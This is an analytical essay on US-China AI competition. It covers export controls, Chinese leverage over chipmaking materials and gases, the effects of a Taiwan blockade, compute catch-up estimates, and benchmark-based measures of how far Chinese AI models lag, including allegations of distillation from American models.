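Without export controls, China would probably have had about a third more compute by the end of 2025, even with no increase in spending. Its companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s. At $25,000 each, roughly the price in several of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s, or about 500,000 H100e more than the H20s provided. Without the smugglers' markup, the money spent on smuggled chips would have bought another 230,000 to 450,000 H100e. Together, these additions would have raised ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 million H100e to between 3.6 and 3.8 million.

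This probably understates the effect, because Chinese companies would have ordered more if they could have bought the best chips openly. More of their compute would also have been in China, where the US government could not cut off access to it.

The effect is larger in 2026. If China had bought 20% of Nvidia's output this year, in line with its old share of Nvidia's revenue, it would have gained about 4.6 million H100e, four times what all Chinese designers will produce. Nvidia's average chip this year is equal to about 3.9 H100e, so China would have needed about 1.2 million chips, costing about $47 billion at $40,000 each. Chinese companies might not have been able to afford that, and Beijing might have limited the purchase to protect Huawei. But with unlimited foreign HBM, Huawei could have made about 4 million H100e in 2026 instead of 880,000.

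The controls will have increased China's compute overall only if the growth of Chinese chipmaking outweighs these losses, which current forecasts suggest won't happen by 2028. In that year, 5% of Nvidia's projected output would be about 5 million H100e, more than three times what Chinese designers are likely to make with Chinese memory. The case that the controls backfire therefore depends on what happens in the 2030s, when China may have its own EUV machines and much more HBM.

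The controls also increase America's computing power. Nvidia can't quickly make more chips when memory and packaging are short, so most of the chips it might have sold to China in 2026 have gone to American companies instead.

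## Could China cut off its rivals' chips?

The United States and its allies can deny China their best chips, but they buy some of the materials for those chips from China, and most of the chips are made in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. China could therefore try to hurt American AI by withholding minerals and chemicals that chip factories need, or by stopping production in Taiwan through a blockade or a war.

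### What chip factories buy from China

American chipmakers spend about $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, and 95% of that goes to companies based in the United States, Europe or Japan. But only 68% of the goods are made in those regions, according to an October 2026 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, summarised in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). A little over 5% originates in China, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). That is only about $1.4 billion a year, but the figure probably understates US dependence on China, because a gas that a Japanese company purifies from Chinese raw material, for example, would count as made in Japan.

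China's position is strongest in raw materials. Ruberry puts its share of the rare earths needed for chipmaking at about 90%. According to the US Geological Survey, China accounts for about 99% of newly produced gallium and just over 80% of mined tungsten. It also controls about 70% of the world's fluorspar, the mineral from which chemical companies get fluorine, according to *The Chemistry of Chips*, a ChinaTalk interview with two specialists. The replacement times below are rough, and assume that buyers outside China start at once and pay well above normal prices.

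| Material | China's share | Use in chipmaking | Time to replace Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | About 99% | Lasers for optical links; radio and power chips | One to three years, by recovering it at existing alumina refineries |
| Germanium | About 60% of refined metal | Silicon-germanium layers in advanced transistors; optical fibre | Two to three years, by recovering it at zinc smelters |
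| Rare earths | About 90% | Magnets in the motors of chipmaking tools; wafer polishing; protective coatings inside etching machines | Several years for refineries, up to a decade for new mines |
| Tungsten | Just over 80% of mining | Tungsten hexafluoride gas, which deposits metal connections | Several years for new mines; recycled scrap helps sooner |
| Fluorspar | About 70% | Hydrofluoric acid and the gases that etch wafers and clean machines | Months where another supplier has spare capacity, years for the full volume |

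China's share of supply is highest for gallium, but losing some other materials would be more dangerous. AI chips are made mainly of silicon, and the United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, so a modest new source would cover much of its demand. In 2025 the aluminium company Alcoa and its partners planned to recover about 100 tonnes a year at a refinery in Western Australia.

Rare earths matter more for chipmaking tools than for the chips themselves. A lithography machine moves its wafer with motors that use powerful rare-earth magnets, and a toolmaker can't easily switch to weaker magnets without redesigning the motors. An interruption in supply would therefore first delay new machines and spare parts, while factories kept running the machines they already had.

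### The gases behind the chips

Cutting off process gases could stop a working factory much faster. The historian Chris Miller and Carl Jackson, who has spent more than 25 years in the specialty gas business, mapped the supply of these gases in the American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (November 2026). They report that the $1 trillion chip industry depends on a gas industry with sales of roughly $5 billion, and that production of the gases most important to leading-edge chips is heavily concentrated.

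The method is to map the supply chain and look for choke points, which can lie well upstream of the company that delivers the gas. In the ChinaTalk interview, Jackson traces the fluorine family as an example:

1. A mine digs up fluorspar.
2. A chemical plant turns it into industrial hydrofluoric acid that is about 99.9% pure. China has around ten very large producers.
3. A specialist distils a small part of that acid to 99.9999% or better for chip factories.
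4. Other plants use the acid to make fluorine, and from it etching gases such as C4F6 and the cleaning gas nitrogen trifluoride (NF3).

Most chipmakers know who sold them their gases but not where the fluorine in them came from. They also keep little in reserve, because safety permits may limit a factory to about a month's supply of hydrofluoric acid and some gases corrode their containers. Jackson counts about 60 chemicals in a typical factory and says it cannot run if any one of them is missing, so a shortage of a chemical that costs $100,000 a year can halt production worth far more.

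Jackson goes further, saying that Taiwan is "100% reliant" on Chinese supply chains and that its factories would shut down if Beijing restricted NF3. But in the same interview he says that a typical factory gets its gases from everywhere except, probably, China. These claims can both be true if the dependence is mostly indirect, through Chinese fluorine in gases that other countries sell. In that case, a ban on NF3 alone would do much less damage than a ban on fluorspar and everything made from it.

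Earlier disruptions give some reason to doubt that factories would close. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both countries were large suppliers of neon, but chip production hardly suffered. An explosion at a Japanese NF3 plant in 2024 also had little effect, because customers found other suppliers and approved their gas. A Chinese embargo would be harder to absorb because it would remove much of the world's spare capacity along with the regular supply. One Chinese producer can make 55,000 tonnes of NF3 a year, almost seven times what all of China uses.

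China's controls on tungsten powder have raised prices abroad. By June 2026, the price of tungsten hexafluoride, a gas used in chipmaking, had reportedly risen by more than 200% as Japanese producers prepared to cut output (Read, 2026, *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens*). *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) treats the episode as a sign of growing vulnerability. But the price also rose because memory makers in South Korea, the United States and China are expanding and need more of the gas (Liu, 2026, *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*). Chipmakers can also afford a steep price rise, because all 60 gases used in chipmaking together make up only about 10% of the cost of making a chip.

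China, in turn, depends on other countries for helium, which chip factories everywhere use for cooling. Its natural gas contains little helium. The country still imports a lot of it, according to *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026). Lost supplies are difficult to replace quickly because helium is shipped at −269°C in containers that cost about $1 million each, and it starts to escape after about 45 days. When the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the world lost access to a plant in Qatar with about 15% of global helium capacity.

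*Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had banned helium exports. Since China is a net importer of helium, the ban probably protects Chinese factories more than it threatens foreign ones. The United States has large helium resources that it could also use as leverage.

China can also withhold finished components. Its share of older chips is now about 40%, and USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), by a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that Chinese overcapacity could drive other producers out of business. China has already withheld chips on a small scale. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in China. The chips cost a few cents each, but Honda had to cut car production in North America within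 weeks. AI servers also need cheap power-management chips, but data-centre builders can outbid carmakers for whatever remains on the market.

### What happened when Beijing used its leverage

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. The ban raised prices but did not stop American chip production. Traders also found ways around it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had surged, even though neither country mines much of it. Before the ban, the US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of GDP.

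Rare earths gave Beijing much more power. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Shipments fell sharply, and some Western car factories had to pause production. That July, the US government lifted its restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China. Patel and colleagues reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to get the rare-earth shipments restarted. This is the clearest evidence that China can trade minerals for compute, though Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the change.

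On 9 October 2025 China announced a much broader system, modelled on the American rules that cover foreign goods made with American technology. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, advanced memory, or the tools and materials used to make them. In principle this would have given Beijing a say over exports by TSMC, Samsung and ASML. Enforcement would have been difficult, because chips and machines pass through many companies that don't track where their magnets come from, but Beijing could have cut off supplies to any violator it caught.

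The main provisions never took effect. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce when they met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. In return, the United States cut some tariffs and suspended an export control that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

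Both suspension dates had passed by early December 2026. Beijing can still restrict supplies even if it has extended the suspensions, because the licensing systems from 2023 and April 2025 were never part of the truce. *Global Supply Chain Risk Assessment*, an anonymous briefing, notes that the legal framework stayed intact throughout and that the ban on sales to military users remained in force. A Trump–Xi summit in May 2026 produced no concrete framework for export controls. The threat of new mineral bans didn't stop Washington from restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips on 19 November.

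Like American chip controls, China's mineral controls encourage the other side to find alternatives. Opening a mine or a gas plant is easier than building an EUV machine. Other countries already know how to refine gallium and rare earths, and largely stopped because China did it more cheaply. Miller and Jackson think complete American self-sufficiency is unrealistic, but that reserves of key minerals, some new plants and backup suppliers approved in advance could greatly reduce China's leverage. Suppliers need advance approval because a chip factory tests every new supplier's gas before using it. These measures would still take years, so a sudden and complete cut-off in 2027 would hurt far more than the same cut-off in 2032.

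### What a blockade of Taiwan would stop

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips (Insurance Journal, 2026), and its share of AI chips is far higher because TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones. Taiwan also packages many of those chips and builds them into servers. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2026, 44.2% more than a year earlier. Data-processing machines made up 33.5% of that, or about $192 billion.

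Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Nvidia's competitors also rely on Taiwan. AMD's Helios system depends on several Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip, Jalapeño.

An effective Chinese blockade could close Taiwan's chip factories within weeks without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. It generates about half its electricity from natural gas but stores less than two weeks' supply. The factories separate nitrogen from the air on site but get most of their other gases by ship or plane. Their helium would last about 45 days and their hydrofluoric acid about a month. Taiwan could delay the closures by burning more coal and rationing power to homes, or the United States could try to escort ships through.

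A 2024 analysis by Bloomberg Economics, published in The Columbian, has output of electronics that use advanced chips falling by 60% in a blockade and 85% in a war. It put the total cost of a war at $10 trillion. The more recent estimate in Insurance Journal covers the first year of a war:

| Economy | Fall in GDP in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
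| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

For the United States, 6.6% of GDP is about $2 trillion. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in a September 2026 report that losing Taiwan's supply chain would cost the United States $1.6 trillion, according to SETN's *美國AI命脈握在台灣 智庫呼籲白宮勿用關稅找麻煩* (2026). The two estimates cover different events, so their similarity isn't strong evidence for either. Any such estimate also depends heavily on how long the crisis lasts and which countries join it.

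### What factories elsewhere could replace

TSMC's first factory in Arizona began making 4 nm chips in 2025, with initial yields as good as those of its established factories, according to McKinsey's *Creating a thriving chemical semiconductor supply chain in America*. Nvidia's Blackwell can be made with that process, but the newer Rubin needs TSMC's 3 nm process. If Taiwan's factories had stopped at the end of 2026, American developers could still have got some new Blackwell dies, but no new Rubin dies.

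Even the Blackwell dies would have been hard to package, because TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan and the American packaging company Amkor doesn't expect to begin production at its large new site in Arizona until 2028. Server assembly is easier to move, because it requires less specialised equipment and Taiwanese manufacturers already have plants in Mexico and the United States.

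Samsung and Intel can also make advanced logic chips outside Taiwan. But chips designed for TSMC's process need extensive changes before either company can make them, which typically take a year or more, and neither has much idle capacity. Samsung's main factories and most of the world's HBM factories are in South Korea, close to the fighting.

McKinsey expects the United States to have about 30% of the world's manufacturing capacity for chips below 10 nm by 2032. Trump has predicted a 50% US share of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new factories will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water. Jackson points out that the US government has spent far more on reshoring factories than on reshoring the chemicals they use, so American factories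 would also need the same imported gases.

A drop in chip supply would hurt immediately because the market has no spare capacity. Chip production was already limiting the growth of AI computing power in May 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that without earlier investment in alternative factories, the United States would have no good options after a serious disruption, whether China took Taiwan by force or peacefully.

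### China's economy is more exposed than America's

A halt in Taiwan's chip supply would also hurt China, probably more than it would hurt the United States. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Epoch modelled both a shock to Taiwan and a broader decoupling in which the two blocs stop trading chips.

The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. They show indirect effects that figures for chip imports alone don't show. For example, if a chip shortage halves production of a motor controller used in washing machines, the washing-machine factory may have to cut its output too, even though it never buys a chip directly. Adding up such effects gives the share of a country's economy that depends on chips at some stage.

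China's high exposure fits its large manufacturing sector, which assembles a large share of the world's phones, computers and appliances and makes up about a quarter of its GDP, compared with about a tenth in the United States. The war estimate in Insurance Journal also has China losing a larger share of its GDP than the United States, but only 1.7 times as large. That estimate includes trade barriers and financial panic as well as chips, so the two ratios don't contradict each other.

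Economic exposure is a poor guide to the effect on AI, however, because most of the chips in products such as washing machines and phones have nothing to do with training models. Huawei gets most of its new logic dies from SMIC in mainland China, while TSMC fabricates nearly every new American AI chip. In a crisis over Taiwan, China's economy would probably suffer more, but America's AI developers would lose a much larger share of their supply of new chips.

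### How long America's installed chips would keep it ahead

A halt in Taiwan would stop the flow of new chips, but the stock of chips already in data centres would keep running. The time China needs to match that stock is:

years to catch up = (US installed compute − Chinese installed compute) ÷ China's annual output

The US stock at the end of 2026 should be about 33 million H100e, if the United States has 72% of the world total, its share of the chips delivered since 2022. The world had about 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled that year, so the world added about 11.4 million. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has since grown at about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, so 2026 should add roughly 28 million and bring the world total to about 46 million.

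China had about 1.8 million H100e on its own territory at the end of 2025 and will make about 1.1 million in 2026, for a total of roughly 3 million. The gap is therefore about 30 million H100e.

| China's annual output | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 1.1 million H100e (all Chinese designers in 2026) | 27 |
| 12 million H100e (low end of the optimistic estimate for Huawei in 2030) | 2.5 |
| 18 million H100e (high end of that estimate) | 1.7 |

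The calculation assumes that:

- the halt begins at the end of 2026 and the United States gets no new AI chips from anywhere;
- existing chips keep working, and nobody sabotages the data centres;
- China's production continues as if there were no war;
- China imports and smuggles no more chips, and loses access to those it rents abroad.

The last two rows of the table are misleading on their own, because China can't produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year in 2027. If its output grew at a steady rate from 1.1 million in 2026 to 15 million in 2030, it would make about 29 million from 2027 through 2030 and catch up around the beginning of 2031. Even this path is very optimistic, because it passes 4 million in 2028, while Epoch AI's main forecast for Huawei that year, with only Chinese memory, is about 1 million.

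If 10% of the chips on both sides failed each year, China would catch up in about 13 years at its 2026 output instead of 27. Catching up would take longer if the US still had some supply of new chips. Five percent of Nvidia's 2026 output is about 1.15 million H100e, slightly more than all Chinese designers will make this year. If Arizona and other sites could provide that much, China would never catch up at its current rate, ignoring chip failures.

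The assumption about Chinese production is probably the most generous to Beijing. In a war, the Netherlands and Japan would almost certainly stop supplying SMIC with spare parts and chemicals. China's supply of smuggled HBM from South Korea would shrink as well.

The United States would mainly lose growth in computing power. If the computing power of AI chips sold only doubled in 2027, and the American share stayed at 72%, the United States would add about 41 million H100e that year, more than everything it had installed before. A year-long halt would prevent most of that growth. American companies would end the year with about eight times as much compute as China, instead of about 18 times as much without the halt. They would also have to divide a fixed stock of compute between serving customers and developing better models.

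### Does dependence on chips protect Taiwan?

Many people in Taiwan and Washington believe the island has a "silicon shield". China needs Taiwanese chips and would lose them in a war, so it has a reason not to start one. The United States needs them too, so it has a reason to defend the island.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, accept the conclusion but give a different reason. If TSMC could make chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, they argue, China could seize its factories, as Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War, and leap to the technological frontier. But conquest would be pointless because TSMC needs Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, all of which would stop arriving. They call this a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. On this view, trade in goods that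 a country can replace does little to prevent war. Russia sold enormous amounts of energy to Europe but found other buyers after invading Ukraine in 2022.

The opposing argument is that China has less reason to avoid a war if it expects to lose access to foreign-made chips anyway. Pham and Scholten discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A country that depends heavily on trade and expects to lose it may see war as the better option. American export controls have already cut Chinese AI companies off from TSMC's best chips, so those companies have less to lose if its factories close. Beijing may also cut the remaining ties itself. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips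 made abroad.

China might also blockade Taiwan to stop the growth of America's computing power, even if doing so badly hurt China. Its leaders might want this if they came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power and that the United States was about to get permanently ahead. A blockade is one of the few ways to stop that growth. The motive gets stronger as Chinese chip factories improve, because China could then make more of its own chips during a blockade while the United States got none from Taiwan.

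The export controls have removed only a small part of the shield, though. China still buys large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips, and Epoch AI's finding suggests that its factories would suffer badly without them. An 11% fall in GDP would be worse than any China has had in decades. A blockade makes more sense as a way to limit America's lead than as a way to win an AI race, which would be slow because the United States would start with about 11 times as much installed compute.

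Economic considerations may neither prompt nor prevent a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Xi has tied his legacy to unification, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that this goal predates modern AI and doesn't depend on any economic benefit. It infers from Beijing's plans to stop using Taiwanese foundries that Beijing isn't pursuing unification to capture them. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, agrees that an invader couldn't restart the factories without foreign inputs, but doubts that the United States can deter Beijing if it sees force as its only route to unification. It also warns that a larger American military effort could persuade Beijing to attack before its chances get worse.

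TSMC's new factories in Arizona would make a blockade of Taiwan less damaging to American AI, which gives China less reason to attempt one. But they would also give Washington less reason to fight for Taiwan, which is why some Taiwanese critics oppose moving TSMC's best technology abroad. Washington's reason to fight should weaken only slightly for the rest of this decade, because the United States will still get most of its AI chips from the island.

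## How far behind does a compute shortage put Chinese AI models?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to nine months behind the best American ones, a short lag for a country with about a seventh of America's compute. Dan Wang gave that compute ratio in *America and China*, a November essay for Freedom Frequency, and put the lag at six to nine months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) got a lower figure by counting the days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December.

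### How researchers measure the lag

In data that run to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese one. Scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number.

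The lag depends heavily on release dates. A model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family scored 145.3 in July 2025, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. Three later Chinese releases, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored about the same or slightly lower, so by the end of December the lag had grown by five months. The scores are also uncertain by about three points either way. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, three points equal two to three months of progress.

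Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out any closed Chinese model that is better. The gap averaged 8 points, which the frontier usually takes seven months to gain, so the frontier must have risen faster than usual in 2026, or in jumps that open-weight models hadn't yet matched.

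The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and keeps some of them secret. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times V4's. On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

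| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
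| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

Much of the disagreement between measures comes from the choice of benchmark. Both models answer nearly every school mathematics question correctly, so that test can't show much difference between them. A developer can also prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked level with American models that were only two months old.

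The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench test, and about level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Small choices in testing also affect the results. The model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

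Stanford's AI Index reported a gap of only 2.7% between US and Chinese models in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). The figure is based on Arena, a public leaderboard where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026), although Stanford's April figure was lower.

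The 2.7% gap makes the two countries look closer than the votes do. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. The best models score around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means users prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. That is still a narrow lead, but many users ask questions that both models answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on the hardest work.

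Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, provided the strongest case that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

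Government tests of hacking skill gave very different results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks that required working attacks on a browser component, K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best American models did so in 20.

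K3's result in hacking doesn't prove that it is equally far behind in other areas. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British institute had earlier found that GLM-5.2 and V4 matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Broad tests with private tasks are the best guide to overall capability, and in mid-2026 they suggested a lag of six to eight months. Raschka's figure for December suggests that the lag has shortened since, though it covers only one model.

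### Why a tenfold gap in compute costs only months

Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose it grows by the same factor every year in both countries. The country behind reaches the leader's present level once its growth has made up the ratio between them:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold. If developers in both countries benefit from the better methods, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. For a tenfold gap in compute, the results are:

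- with shared efficiency growth: ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 2.30 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months
- with hardware growth alone: ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5 = 2.30 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 2.5 years

| Compute ratio | Sixfold efficiency growth | Threefold efficiency growth | Hardware growth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (Wang's estimate) | 9 months | 12 months | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10 months | 14 months | 2.5 years |
| 26 (Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2026) | 14 months | 19 months | 3.6 years |
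| 100 | 20 months | 27 months | 5.0 years |

Because the formula uses logarithms, the lag grows much more slowly than the compute ratio. With 15-fold annual growth, each doubling of the ratio adds only about three months. Faster growth shortens the lag for a given ratio, but each month of lag then represents a larger gap in effective compute. In this calculation, a model that is 10 months behind has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

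Epoch AI's data show that training has become more efficient. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scored 126 on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about a fifth as many and scored 145. More compute also doesn't guarantee a higher score. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, over seven times as many as GPT-5, but scored lower than GPT-5. The compute estimates for both models are speculative because neither company published the figure.

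### What the formula assumes

The formula fits the broad measures quite well. A sevenfold compute ratio gives a lag of nine months, compared with CAISI's figures of eight months for DeepSeek V4 and six for GLM-5.2. But it doesn't easily fit a lag of 93 days, which would correspond to a compute ratio of only two.

Comparing national compute totals treats each country as a single developer. A company's position depends on its own compute and how much of it goes to research, so a Chinese company that concentrates on one model can get closer to American developers than the national ratio suggests. American developers also use a lot of their compute to serve customers, which leaves less for research. On the other hand, China's smaller total is split among many companies that train competing models.

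The formula also assumes a constant compute ratio. The ratio is probably rising in 2026, because Chinese chipmakers will produce so little compared with Nvidia. The effect on models may come later, since developers need time to install and use new chips.

The most important assumption is that Chinese developers get new methods as soon as American ones do. If every method arrived three months late, China would lose a further factor of about 1.6 in efficiency, and the lag would grow by two months. This modest increase helps explain why secrecy has not kept Chinese developers far behind. American companies now publish little about their best models, but employees change jobs, and a released product such as OpenAI's o1 shows that an approach works.

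Chinese developers also invent their own ways to save compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and the final run took less than two months. DeepSeek saved memory by compressing the information the model keeps about earlier text, and saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Its later models are still cheap to run. CAISI found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

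A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a strong reason to look for such savings. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies, which have far more chips, could use them too, and the methods narrow the gap only until American companies adopt them.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a rival's compute without having its chips. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are most useful when they include reasoning steps or show an agent completing a long task.

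Distillation saves compute because finding a good solution is usually harder than learning from one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. If a weak model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, most of that compute is wasted. A stronger model can supply a correct solution right away. Distillation doesn't replace pre-training, though, and a developer can't start distilling until the stronger model is available.

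The scale of the copying is disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. That would still be a lot of data for post-training, where fewer but good examples can change a model's behaviour considerably. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, so the alleged copying would explain little of DeepSeek's progress.

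A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms sell data that Chinese developers use for training. Part of the report is classified. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts told Fortune that this wasn't the only explanation for the companies' progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

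Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be indirect evidence of distillation. The Decoder connects it to an accusation by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot distilled a model from Anthropic. Distillation could cause this weakness because American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so anyone copying their models would collect few examples. But GLM-5.2, unlike Kimi K3, lags less in hacking (about four months) than overall (six months). Moonshot may instead have put less effort into this skill.

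If distillation doubled what Chinese developers got from their compute, it would shorten China's lag by three months, assuming 15-fold yearly growth. That could explain a good part of the difference between the nine months in the formula and the three that Raschka measured. Little public evidence exists about the true factor, which probably varies by company and by skill.

If distillation matters this much, the lag also depends on what American companies do. In the LessWrong essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, purchased training tasks and espionage. They single out distillation because it is important and relatively easy to prevent. American developers can verify customers, look for suspicious patterns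 of use and hide their models' reasoning. Chinese developers who get within three months of the frontier by copying American models might find it much harder to move past it.

### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have used Huawei's chips more readily for inference than for training. A server failure during inference interrupts a few users, but in a large training run thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step, so one fault can stop them all until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours, and a cluster of 50,000 about every hour.

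After the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, Chinese officials encouraged the company to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, that DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run even after Huawei sent a team of engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

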